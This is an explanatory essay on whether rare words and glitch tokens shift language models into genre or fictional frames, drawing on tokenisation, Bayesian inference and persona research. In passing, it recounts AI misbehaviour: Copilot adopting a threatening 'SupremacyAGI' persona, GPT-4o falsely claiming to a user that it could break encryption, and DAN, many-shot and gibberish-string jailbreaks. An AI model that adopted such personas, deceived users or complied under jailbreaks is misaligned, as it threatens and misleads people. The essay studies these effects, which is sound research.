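# How rare words in a prompt can shift language models into fictional or genre frames

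## What are rare words, genres and fictional frames to a language model?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They produce text by predicting what comes next in a document, which they learn to do from an enormous number of books, web pages and forum posts. Some words appear mostly in one kind of document. "Eldritch" appears largely in horror fiction and fantasy games, and "beseech" in prayers and old plays. If a user puts such a word into a prompt (the text a model receives), the model may reply in the style of that kind of document, even when the user wanted a plain answer. It may even enter a fictional frame, meaning that it continues the exchange as if it were a story or a role-play, whether or not anyone asked for one.

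A rare word may have an effect because it is rare or because of the kind of text it usually appears in. "Eldritch" is both rare and associated with a particular kind of text, which is much of why the subject is hard to study.

### Rare words and rare tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb that one token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, in English. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts typical vocabularies at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A vocabulary of that size cannot include every name, typo and new word, so the model needs a way to represent words that are not in it.

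The usual solution is byte-pair encoding, which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted from a data-compression technique. The algorithm starts with single characters. It merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a large body of text into a new symbol, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose. In English, "t" and "h" would merge early, and "th" would soon merge with "e". A common word therefore ends up as a single token, while a rare word stays in pieces because those pieces appear together too rarely to be merged.

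GPT-4's tokeniser leaves "cat", "sat" and "mat" whole. The notebook *TokenizationExamples* (2026) shows it splitting the archaic "'twixt" into an apostrophe, "tw", "ix" and "t", and "loyalest" into "lo", "y", "ale" and "st". A reader would split "loyalest" into "loyal" and "est". *KL3M Tokenizers* (2025) notes that this is a general weakness of byte-pair encoding, because it merges by frequency, which need not match linguistic intuition.

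So a rare word is usually a rare sequence of fairly common tokens. The model has to combine the pieces of "'twixt", which it does in its inner layers, where each token's numerical representation takes in information from the tokens before it. This can go wrong, and Barolo lists weaker performance on rare and specialised terms among the drawbacks of splitting words. An odd reply to an odd word may therefore mean only that the model handled the word badly, with no genre involved. A glitch token, by contrast, is a rare token in the strict sense, since it has its own place in the vocabulary but was almost absent from the training text.

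### How rare is rare?

Psychologists who study reading have a convenient measure of word frequency, the Zipf scale, which van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues (2014), in *SUBTLEX-UK*, introduced:

Zipf value = log₁₀ (occurrences per billion words)

A word one step lower on the scale is ten times rarer. Van Heuven and colleagues counted about 201 million words of BBC subtitles from 2010 to 2012. In that count, "and" scores about 7, "fantasy" 4, "dumpling" 3, "doorkeeper" 2 and "harelip" 1, which means one occurrence per 100 million words. They put the boundary between low-frequency and high-frequency words between 3 and 4.

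About 80% of the distinct words in the subtitles occur less than once per million words, even though most running text consists of common words. Rare words must appear constantly in a model's training data, in recipes and court reports as much as in ghost stories, so it is doubtful that rarity alone could signal anything very specific.

"Proofread" is listed at 1, alongside "harelip". Proofreading is an ordinary activity, but people on television seldom mention it. A word's frequency depends on the body of text in which it is counted. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can count words in the training data, because developers tend to keep its composition private. Researchers use public lists instead. Speer describes *wordfreq*, one of the best known, as a snapshot of usage up to about 2021 that is unlikely to receive new data. Such lists are good enough to show that "dumpling"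 is rarer than "and", but I would trust them much less to rank two very rare words.

### Register and genre

Linguists sort texts by the situations in which people use them. Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as a variety of language that goes with a particular situation, such as conversation or a news report, and that has typical words and grammar because those suit the purpose. Take one plain request in three registers:

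- Casual: "hey, how do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?"
- Legal: "The undersigned hereby requests instructions for the removal of candle wax from a tablecloth."
- Liturgical: "I beseech thee, teach thy servant how candle wax may depart from a tablecloth."

A genre is a recognised kind of text with its own conventions, such as a horror story or a lab report. Biber and Conrad give most weight to the conventions that shape a complete text, such as the way a letter opens and closes.

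Text can signal a genre without using rare words. "Once upon a time" signals a fairy tale with four very common words. Biber and Conrad single out "I", "you" and questions as marks of conversation, and both pronouns are at the very top of the Zipf scale. Conversely, "doorkeeper" and "sunshade" are rare but don't point strongly to any one kind of text. The liturgical request above would therefore make a poor experiment, because it changes the register and adds a less common word, "beseech", at the same time.

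Language models are trained on very unequal amounts of these varieties. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) uses a large English web collection whose documents were automatically labelled by register. It contains about 695 billion tokens of informational description and 545 billion of narrative, but 20 billion of song lyrics and poems. "Narrative" here mostly means news and blogs, so the figure is a poor guide to the amount of fiction. The team then trained small models, each on a single register. The narrative model did well on questions about social situations and badly on science. This shows that the register of the training text affects what a model can do, but not that a word in a prompt can shift a model into that register.

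Storytelling is also spread unevenly across training data. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) scored about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open training collection, for features such as conflict and focalization (how much a character's perspective filters the events). Reddit posts and the old books of Project Gutenberg scored high on both, and Wikipedia scored low. They deliberately sampled a higher proportion of narrative than Dolma contains. Their findings make it plausible that a model could associate certain wording with storytelling, but they did not test any effect on model behaviour.

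### From text prediction to an assistant

In the first stage of training, a model receives some text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "The study found that", in Barolo's illustration, "participants" might get 8% and "women" 6%. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

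Developers call the result a base model. It can continue any kind of text because its training covered every kind, and good prediction depends on identifying the kind of document. A short passage can be enough for this. In an experiment described in Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, the writer gave 143 words of a colleague's recent article to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model named the right author, although the article was newer than the model. It imitated his style poorly when it continued the article, so recognising a source and imitating it are separate abilities.

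A base model doesn't work well as an assistant. Given "What's the capital of France?", it may continue with more quiz questions, since lists of such questions are common on the web. But if the same question appears in a transcript between the labels "User" and "Assistant", the most likely continuation is an answer.

Post-training builds on that trick. Developers first train the model on example conversations with good replies. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 13,000 of them. Then people rank alternative replies, and further training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. This creates the assistant persona, a helpful character that the model produces by default.

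Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model remains a predictor of many possible characters after post-training, which selects and refines one of them. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, describes the user as talking to "a character—the Assistant—in an AI-generated story". Its researchers have measured a range of such characters inside models, with consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other. If this picture is right, a word from horror fiction is a hint that the story might be of another sort, and it competes with the effects of post-training that favour the assistant. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

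### Style, identity and conduct

A strange prompt could change a reply in several ways, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

The mildest shift is a change of style. The model answers the request about candle wax with "thee" and "thou", but its advice is still sound. Researchers can measure the change in style by counting words and grammatical features.

A prompt can also change the identity a model claims. In February 2024, users of Microsoft's Copilot found a prompt in which the user complains about Copilot's "new name, SupremacyAGI" and about being legally required to worship it. Copilot often replied that SupremacyAGI was its name, and threatened users who objected. Microsoft blocked the prompt within days. The invented name was unusual, but the prompt also supplied the whole premise in ordinary English, so we cannot attribute the episode to a rare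 word.

Context can also change what a model asserts or agrees to do. Understanding AI recounts the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who had devised his own mathematics. Over several weeks in 2025, GPT-4o insisted to him, falsely, that it could break all known encryption. Such cases may involve persona drift, in which a model gradually moves away from its assistant persona during a conversation, as each flattering reply becomes part of the text it is continuing and makes the next more likely. Compliance can change much faster. The "DAN" prompt of December 2022 told ChatGPT to pretend to be a character free of all rules, and the model then supplied material that it would normally have refused. Both cases involved everyday vocabulary, so they do not show whether rare words have these effects.

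The three kinds of change can occur separately. For example, a model can write in biblical English and still get the facts right, or mislead someone in a friendly assistant voice. When a user requests a story, a false statement by one of its characters is not an error. It is a problem when the user asks a real question and the model gives an answer that belongs in a story.

### A weak claim and a strong one

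The weak form of the claim is that unusual words change a model's style, and there is good reason to believe something close to it. People adapt their language to whoever they are talking to, which linguists call accommodation, and *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) reports that models' style also converges on their input. That finding concerns style in general, so it is more relevant to register than to rare words. The adaptation also has limits. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues had seven post-trained models write in five registers, from conversation to fiction, and compared 67 linguistic features with those of human texts. Every model differed measurably from the human writers in every register.

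The strong version of the claim is that unusual words change a model's persona, the truthfulness of what it asserts, and its willingness to comply. This claim needs far more evidence, and showing that unusual words change a model's style does not provide it.

One result makes the strong form look less far-fetched. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that developers had trained to use archaic bird names, and which then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. They argue that the old names are evidence of a nineteenth-century speaker, who would give that number. If they are right, the effect came from the period of the vocabulary, and its rarity was incidental. But training on the bird names changed the model itself, and a word in a prompt, which changes only the text the model is continuing, may well have a weaker effect.

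A second result points to a different mechanism. Automated searches have found strings of near-gibberish that make some models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that these strings work by suggesting a more compliant character to the model, and think they more likely exploit something like a software bug. If so, strange input can change compliance without involving genre or story, and an experimenter who gets a startling reply to an archaic word has to rule this out before attributing the reply to scripture or horror fiction. Nobody seems to have run the decisive experiment yet, which would vary rarity and genre independently.

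## Why could a rare word reveal more about genre than a common one?

If good prediction depends on identifying the kind of document, every word in a prompt is a clue, but some are much more useful than others. "The" is about equally common in ghost stories and tax guides, so it hardly helps distinguish them, whereas "eldritch" hardly ever appears in a tax guide. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the amount by which each word should change the probability of a genre. Several groups of researchers have argued that language models behave roughly as if they applied this rule.

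### Odds and likelihood ratios

Suppose a prompt can belong to only two kinds of text: fiction, or assistant-style text (ordinary requests followed by helpful answers). Bayes' rule then gives:

posterior odds of fiction = prior odds of fiction × LR(word 1) × LR(word 2) × …

LR(word) = P(word | fiction) / P(word | assistant-style text)

The prior odds are the odds of fiction before looking at the words, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(word | fiction) is the word's share of all words in fiction. LR, the likelihood ratio, is how many times as probable the word is in fiction as in assistant-style text. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers the odds of fiction.

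A word's ratio depends on how much rarer it is in one kind of text than in the other, not on how rare it is overall. If the word became a thousand times rarer in both, the ratio would stay the same.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. They start from prior odds of 1:99, which is a 1% chance of fiction.

| Words in the prompt | Odds of fiction | Probability of fiction |
|---|---|---|
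| One common word, ratio 1.5 | 1.5 : 99 | 1.5% |
| One rare word, ratio 100 | 100 : 99 | 50% |
| Two such rare words, independent | 10,000 : 99 | 99% |
| Two such rare words, but the second has a ratio of only 3 once the first is known | 300 : 99 | 75% |

The last row is more realistic for two words from the same genre. The horror writer H. P. Lovecraft often used both "eldritch" and "cyclopean", and a non-fiction essay about him may well contain both. Once "eldritch" has appeared, "cyclopean" is less surprising in non-fiction, so it adds less evidence than it would alone. Multiplying the two words' separate ratios therefore counts the same evidence twice. The correct ratio for the second word is its probability in fiction given the first word, divided by its probability in assistant-style text given the first word.

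Treating words as independent can also understate the evidence. "Once upon a time" has a high ratio as a phrase, although each of its four words has a ratio near 1. Common words can also add up: about eleven independent words with a ratio of 1.5 provide as much evidence as one word with a ratio of 100. This may be how the base model that Understanding AI tested could name an author from a short passage of ordinary journalism. Similarly, a businesslike prompt can outweigh one strange word. If "eldritch" has a ratio of 100 and ten other words mildly favor assistant-style text, each with a ratio of two thirds, the probability of fiction falls back below 2%.

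The effect of a rare word also depends heavily on the prior odds of fiction. If those odds were 1:9,999 instead of 1:99, a single word with a ratio of 100 would raise the probability of fiction only to about 1%. Nobody has measured the prior odds for a commercial chatbot, but they are probably low. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) attributes some of the stylistic habits of language models to a mismatch between mixed training text and uses that mostly call for formal, expository answers. The labels that mark the turns of a chat are also strong evidence that the text is a chat. Marks and colleagues found that without them, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem about cats as if it were a line in a programmer's notebook file.

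### What rarity allows

No probability can be greater than 1, so P(word | fiction) is at most 1. It follows that:

LR(word) ≤ 1 / P(word | assistant-style text)

The word "the" makes up roughly one in twenty words in assistant-style text, so it can be at most 20 times as frequent in another genre. A word that occurs once in a million words of assistant-style text can be up to a million times as frequent in another genre, so it could reveal more about genre than a common word.

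The ceiling is very loose, though. A word would reach it only if novels consisted entirely of that word. For all but the most common words, how people use the word limits the ratio far more than the ceiling does. A word with a high ceiling may still have a low ratio. For example, a rare technical term may be just as rare in fiction as in a chatbot's answers, or much rarer.

We can check this with counts from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a collection of about a billion words from eight genres. wordfrequency.info's *Word frequency data* lists counts by genre for sample words at several levels of frequency, and ngrams.info gives the size of each genre, such as 119.5 million words for fiction and 121.0 million for academic writing. The ratios below divide a word's rate in fiction by its rate in academic writing or on general web pages. Academic writing and web pages stand in for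 chatbot answers, because the corpus has no genre for those.

| Word | Occurrences | Texts | Fiction ÷ academic | Fiction ÷ web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guess (verb) | 159,454 | 74,761 | 15 | 1.7 |
| mom | 158,511 | 44,697 | 28 | 2.7 |
| redhead | 1,766 | 1,209 | 28 | 8.2 |
| firebird | 372 | 69 | 77 | 47 |
| twisty | 372 | 341 | 13 | 2.6 |
| strafe | 372 | 319 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| glutamate | 372 | 159 | 0 | 0 |
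| sheerly | 45 | 45 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

"Firebird" and "glutamate" are equally rare, at about 2.6 on the Zipf scale, but "firebird" is strong evidence of fiction and "glutamate" is strong evidence against it. "Glutamate", the name of a brain chemical, occurs 126 times in academic writing and never in fiction. "Sheerly" is the rarest word in the table, yet it provides almost no evidence about genre. "Mom" is about ninety times as common as "redhead" and separates fiction from academic writing just as well. Eight words are too few to establish whether rare words have larger ratios on average, but they do show that a word's frequency is a poor guide to its ratio.

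How strongly a word suggests fiction depends on the word and, almost as much, on the kind of text fiction is compared with. "Guess" looks like a good sign of fiction next to academic prose but a weak one next to web pages. A chatbot's usual answers probably fall somewhere between the two.

*CORPORA AND AI / LLMs*, a comparison that uses the same corpus, lists "significant" among its academic words. The word is hardly rare, with more than 60,000 occurrences in the academic texts, yet it is 35 times as frequent there as in fiction. Given how seldom novelists use it, the highest possible ratio would be about 70,000.

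### Very rare words and thin evidence

The ratio for a very rare word can depend on just a few documents. "Firebird" appears in only 69 texts, while "twisty", with the same total number of occurrences, appears in 341. The corpus's dispersion score, which wordfrequency.info's *Sample entries* describes as showing how evenly a word is spread, is 0.15 for "firebird" and 0.89 for "twisty". A few novels about a firebird could account for most of the word's 305 occurrences in fiction, and without them the ratio of 77 might be far lower. Repeating such a word in a prompt adds little evidence, because a text that contains it once tends to contain it several times.

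"Glutamate" has the opposite problem. Taken literally, its ratio of zero means that a single use of the word rules out fiction, whatever words follow. That is wrong, since a novelist can write about a chemist. Statisticians usually deal with this by adding a small amount to every count, but the choice of amount is arbitrary and affects the result. If they add half an occurrence to each count, "glutamate" favours academic writing over fiction by about 250 to 1. If they add a whole one, the ratio falls to about 125 to 1.

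A language model learns from far more text than this corpus holds. A word as frequent as "firebird" would occur hundreds of thousands of times in the web collection that Myntti and colleagues used, which has more than a trillion tokens. Evidence therefore becomes thin only for much rarer words, or for words that cluster in a few sources. For a glitch token, which has almost no occurrences in any genre, the likelihood account gives no useful prediction.

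Models seem to have learned many of these associations. *CORPORA AND AI / LLMs* reports a test in which GPT-4o and Google's Gemini sorted 60 adjectives into six genres. GPT-4o agreed with the corpus on 41 and Gemini on 35, while guessing would have got about 10. Both recognised every academic word. Their mistakes mostly involved neighbouring genres, such as fiction and television, but both also offered "spectral" as a typical word of fiction. It is about five times as frequent in academic writing, presumably because physicists and statisticians use it. If a similar association affects a model's replies, a question about spectral analysis might shift the reply slightly towards ghost stories, even though the word is more common in academic writing. However, the test asked models *about* words, and their answers may not match how those words affect unrelated replies.

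### Do language models make this inference?

Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 would complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". This puzzled researchers in 2021, because nobody had trained it to learn from examples in a prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the ability is a by-product of learning to recognise kinds of document. Xie, Liang and colleagues assumed that every training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual pattern of a short biography, which governs what tends to follow what. To predict the next word, a model must infer the concept from the words so far. Its prediction is an average over all the concepts, weighted by how probable each is given the prompt.

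Their proof uses r, the average log-likelihood ratio per example between a wrong concept and the right one. After n examples, the wrong concept's weight relative to the right one changes by a factor of exp(n × r). If r is negative for every wrong concept, these factors shrink towards zero as n grows, leaving only the right concept. This requires the examples to distinguish the concepts by more than the noise from the prompt's unnatural form. The form is unnatural because real biographies do not jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Longer examples help because each word can add evidence.

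Xie and colleagues then trained small models on an artificial language with five concepts and vocabularies of 50 to 150 symbols. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. The models failed to learn from examples when the training data had only one concept, or when the prompt came from a concept missing from that data. A model of this kind can recognise only genres that were in its training data. The fit with Bayes' rule was imperfect, because a simple product of likelihood ratios is the same in any order, but accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between orderings of the same four examples. The experiment supports the idea that models infer a kind of document, but it provides no evidence about rare words, since its artificial symbols do not belong to genres such as horror or scripture.

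*Learning Source Structure* (2026) adds more recent support from synthetic data. It reports that small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, come close to ideal Bayesian prediction. The account also predicts that a model will adapt slowly when the source of a text changes partway through. If that holds for chatbots, a strange word should have less effect after fifty ordinary turns than in an opening message. The experiments used at most 64 symbols and 26 million parameters, so this remains a conjecture about large models.

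The closest test on real chat models comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They worked mainly with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that had been through post-training. They filled the prompt with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had already answered as, say, a narcissist or a psychopath would, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same vein. In logarithms, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

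log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Each piece of evidence therefore raises the log-odds by a step, and the probability follows an S-shaped curve. The probability barely changes at first, then rises sharply with a little more evidence. The model's answers followed such a curve, and the fitted formula predicted measurements left out of the fitting with a correlation of 0.98. The illustrative figures of 1%, 50% and 99% above lie on a curve of the same shape. If this account is right, a rare word that appears to do nothing in one prompt might have a large effect in another that was already close to the steep part of the curve.

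Bigelow and colleagues also had to give less weight to repeated evidence. In their formula, N examples count as N to the power 1 − α, so if α were 0.5, sixteen examples would count as four. This resembles the discount for correlated words, but they adopted it because earlier studies had found the same pattern, and did not trace it to correlation. They estimated the prior odds and the size of each step from the model's behaviour, so their result supports the shape of the curve but does not show whether the steps match word frequencies in the training text. The study also did not test the effect of rarity, because every piece of evidence was a full question and answer.

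Some evidence also counts against a strictly Bayesian reading. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports a finding from the same year that language models violate the martingale property. Roughly, this property means that someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads should expect their forecast to be 60%, on average, after the next toss. A Bayesian learner must satisfy this property when the order of the data carries no information, but the models did not. The formula is probably best treated as an approximation of how models behave, since they may not multiply ratios internally.

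### From a kind of text to a kind of character

Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to characters. In their persona selection model, the first stage of training teaches a language model a distribution over personas. Each example in post-training then acts as evidence about the assistant, adding weight to hypotheses that predicted the desired reply and removing it from the others. The result is still a distribution, so a particular conversation can shift it further. They explain many-shot jailbreaks, which are prompts packed with examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests, as overwhelming evidence that this particular assistant obeys. In the formula, post-training sets prior odds that heavily favour the helpful assistant, and the prompt supplies the likelihood ratios.

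Inferring the assistant's character from the type of document is less secure when the evidence is the user's vocabulary. The word "eldritch" in a user's message is evidence about the user, and a level-headed assistant could plausibly answer a florid user. For the word to change the reply, the model must also have learned that both parties to such an exchange tend to belong to the same genre, as they do in a novel or an online role-play. Models tend to converge on a user's style, which suggests that some such link exists for style but doesn't establish one for identity or honesty.

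Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, examined what models encode about the person who wrote a prompt. They collected about 275,000 messages from each of three small chat models by asking it to write as users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to distinguish warm writers from cold ones and competent writers from incompetent ones. The best probes scored between 75 and 90 out of 100 on F1, a measure of accuracy, and in most layers of the network they beat a classifier that only counted words. But when the models were asked directly for their impression of the user, their answers were close to chance because they nearly always chose "warm" and "competent".

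The word-counting classifier scored nearly 20% higher on impressions of warmth than on impressions of competence. Deas and McKeown suggest that warm and cold messages differ in their choice of words, while competence shows more in style, such as casual spelling. A model may therefore pick up a register that no single word indicates, and studying prompts one word at a time would miss it.

Across 2,000 real opening messages, higher warmth and competence scores also predicted better replies, as judged by a larger model, and low competence scores predicted more hedging. The impressions may not have caused these differences, since a muddled request is harder to answer well whoever wrote it. Deas and McKeown controlled for content better by comparing paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The probes rated the writers of the African American Language versions as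 less competent and, to a smaller extent, less warm. Wording can therefore change what a model encodes about a writer even when the content stays much the same. The study examined style and dialect, but it did not vary the rarity of words or look for fictional frames.

### Does post-training override the inference?

Post-training might cancel any inference about genre. Marks and colleagues report evidence that post-training does more than adjust the odds of different documents. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability problem and a script for poisoning a city's water supply, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's text. The model chose the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other side 1%. Across many versions of the test, the base model was typically close to even. A model that only predicts documents should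 give both sides about equal odds. So a post-trained model might well classify a prompt as horror fiction and still reply like an assistant.

But post-training does not always keep a model in the assistant's voice. Marks and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 4.5 answered with a long stretch of Python code when a user's entire message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets. Programmers use exactly that string as a placeholder in scripts that call a chatbot, and those scripts contain chat labels too, so the conversation's format was little evidence against code. The likelihood ratio favoring code must have been enormous. "Prompt" is an everyday word, so the string's strong association with code did not depend on a rare word. This is a single anecdote, though, and the model produced code rather than a story.

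Post-training could leave the model's inference about genre intact and change only how the model uses it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this distinction on six open base models and their post-trained versions, though for a different judgement, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two classes well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. On average, post-training made the answers worse. It had the opposite effect when the models judged whether negated statements were true. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models failed to use it in their answers, and post-training fixed this. If genre works similarly, a chat model still represents a prompt as scripture or horror, and its post-training determines whether that shows in the reply.

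Laubrock also told the models how common AI-written texts were, which gave them the prior odds. Base models adjusted their answers less than Bayes' rule requires, and most post-trained models adjusted them more. Chat models may therefore overreact when told outright what kind of text to expect, though this does not show how they weigh a single word.

In a final experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to a model's training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but were reversed on chat messages. A developer who trains a model to stay in character when given archaic verse should therefore check separately that it also does so when given horror fiction.

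## When does a single rare token act like a switch?

If a model treats words as evidence about genre, one rare word in an ordinary request should usually change the reply only slightly, because the surrounding words are evidence for an ordinary reply. But a few tokens have had much larger effects. In early 2023, a polite one-line request containing one of them could make GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, insult the user or start talking about gods. An input that switches a model to a distinct behaviour like this is called a trigger. Some triggers are accidents of how developers build a model's vocabulary, and others are trained in deliberately.

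### How glitch tokens arise

Developers build the tokeniser before they train the model, often from different text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, trace glitch tokens to this mismatch. A string that is frequent in the tokeniser's text gets its own token. If the developers then leave that text out of the training data, the model is barely trained on that token.

A human reader who meets an unfamiliar word can at least look at its letters, but a model receives only the token's embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random and that training adjusts when the token occurs. After training, a common token's embedding holds a great deal of information about its meaning and use, while the embedding of a token that never occurred may still be close to its random starting point.

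Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across the problem by accident while grouping tokens by the similarity of their embeddings. They kept finding the same strange strings near the centres of the groups. One was ' SolidGoldMagikarp', a Reddit username (the leading space is part of the token). When they asked ChatGPT to repeat it, ChatGPT answered "distribute". Other strings looked like code from online shops or logs from video games.

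Rumbelow and Watkins then had a GPT-3 model repeat all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and tried the failures again on ChatGPT. That left 374 problem tokens. They called 241 of them "merely confused", such as the fragment "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". The other 133, about a quarter of one per cent of the vocabulary, were "truly weird" and produced the evasions, insults and religious talk that made the discovery famous.

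Byte-pair encoding explains the fragments, because once it has merged short tokens into a longer one, the short ones may hardly ever occur alone. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found such a pair in Qwen3.8, a recent open model. "Infrastructure" is a normal token, but "rastructure", an intermediate step in building it, is a glitch token. A token can therefore be rare even though its letter sequence is common on the web.

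In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) showed three older models examples of strings being repeated, then gave them a new string.

| Model | Glitch tokens repeated, of 85 | English words repeated, of 100 | Nonsense strings repeated, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 | 82 | 89 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-J's failures to repeat text came from tokens that lacked training rather than from the rarity of words. It repeated all of the random nonsense, which is rarer than any dictionary word, presumably because the tokens were familiar from training. An archaic word such as "'twixt" shouldn't fail in this way if its tokens are well trained.

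### The strings ' petertodd' and ' Leilan'

Most glitch tokens produced nonsense without much of a theme. Watkins (2023), in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, describes two that seemed to evoke a character, which makes them the closest thing in this literature to a rare token that shifts a model into a fictional frame.

The string ' petertodd' is the username of Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, but Watkins stresses that the findings are about the token and not the man. The findings come from three versions of GPT-3: the base model davinci, the early instruction-following model davinci-instruct-beta, and the later text-davinci-003, which had more post-training.

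When Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat the string ' petertodd' "immediately!", it spelled out, in hyphenated capitals, "nothing is fair in this world of madness!" Many of its poems about the token described tyrants, decay and the end of the world, while fewer were cheerful or about cryptocurrency. Watkins also asked, 250 times per story, which character was most closely related to the token. For the Bible, Satan was the most common answer, with 75, followed by Judas with 22. For *Doctor Who*, the villainous Master got 151 answers and the Doctor got 55.

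These counts need a baseline, because Satan is famous and a model might name him fairly often for any string it can't interpret. The answers were also less villainous in some settings. Prometheus was the most frequent figure from Greek mythology, and Shiva and Vishnu were the most frequent Hindu deities. Even so, 151 of 250 answers naming one villain is a lot to attribute to chance.

The model text-davinci-003 behaved quite differently. Watkins had it write 2,000 poems about ' petertodd', using a prompt that introduced a helpful and friendly AI assistant. It mostly wrote about something else:

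- 1,042 poems (52%) named ' Leilan', often as a moon goddess.
- 488 (24%) named ' Pyrrha', and 485 (24%) ' Skydragon'.
- 168 (8%) named ' Tsukuyomi', a Japanese moon deity.
- 12 named ' petertodd'. Watkins prints this as 6%, but 12 of 2,000 is 0.6%.

The counts for the four substitute names add up to more than 2,000, so some poems named more than one. ' Leilan' and ' Skydragon' are also glitch tokens, so a user who asked for a poem about one badly learned string usually got a poem about another.

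Watkins then tested ' Leilan' directly by having the models complete the sentence "Leilan is the archetype of" hundreds of times. The table gives the share of completions that mentioned each theme.

| Model | Goddess | Motherhood | Mesopotamia | Moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 43% | 32% | 6% | 3% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 67% | 58% | 1% | 10% |
| text-davinci-003 | 93% | 66% | 87% | 8% |

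The goddess appears in every model's output, but the moon is almost absent. The moon was prominent in the poems, but poems often mention it anyway. The word "archetype" also makes gods and mothers more likely to appear, so a run with an invented name would be needed to tell how much the token contributed.

### Inherited genre or plain malfunction?

The model may have learned what kind of text the token belongs to and continued with that kind of text, which is how "eldritch" is supposed to work. Or it may have been unable to interpret the token and produced whatever the rest of the prompt made likely.

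The origin of ' Leilan' gives some support to inheritance. The name belongs to a character in *Puzzle & Dragons*, a Japanese mobile game full of deities and monsters. The blogger nostalgebraist found mangled log files from the game in the public part of the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary. The logs would have made the name frequent enough to get its own token, but it probably appeared very rarely in the model's training data. Watkins found two fan stories from 2015 in which Leilan fights Satan, and also noted an archaeological site in Syria called Tell Leilan, in a region where people once worshipped the goddess Ishtar. If a few such documents gave the token all its meaning, ' Leilan' is an extreme case of the "firebird" problem.

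The fit is loose, though, because Leilan in the game is a fire dragon with flaming swords and has no connection to the moon or motherhood. The archaeological explanation also has to explain why mentions of Mesopotamia jump from 1% in one GPT-3 model to 87% in another. The three models were trained differently after GPT-3's original release, which may explain the jump, but then the association didn't come only from the text in which the name occurred.

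Other dragon tokens provide similar evidence. When Rumbelow and Watkins put ' Dragonbound', a term from the same game, into twelve wordings of their request, davinci-instruct-beta replied only "Deity" every time. That is hard to explain unless the model had learned something about the contexts in which the token appears. But they saw such consistency with only one other token, a piece of web code.

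Much of the remaining evidence suggests a malfunction. Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that about 15% of the many thousands of replies from davinci-instruct-beta contained the fragment ' newcom', whichever glitch token they used. The fragment comes from "newcomer" and is unrelated to Reddit names or shop software. A model that gives the same odd answer to unrelated inputs is probably falling back on a default.

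The older models also fit this reading. GPT-2 and GPT-J mostly answered the same requests with bland evasions and apologies. Occasionally GPT2-xl produced declarations such as "I am the one who is the most powerful among the demons", or recited the opening of the Ten Commandments. Rumbelow and Watkins report this for their glitch tokens in general, most of which came from software and forums, so it doesn't show that a particular token switches the model into scripture. Scripture is among the most widely copied texts, and a model without a better clue may fall back on it.

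Many glitch tokens could not evoke a genre at all because their embeddings are so close together. In GPT-J, a typical token's embedding lies about 1.0 from the average of all embeddings, on an arbitrary scale. The embeddings of ' SolidGoldMagikarp' and 'StreamerBot' each lie 0.063 from that average, so they are at most about 0.13 apart. The model therefore gets nearly the same input from both tokens and has very little basis for associating one with Reddit and the other with video streaming.

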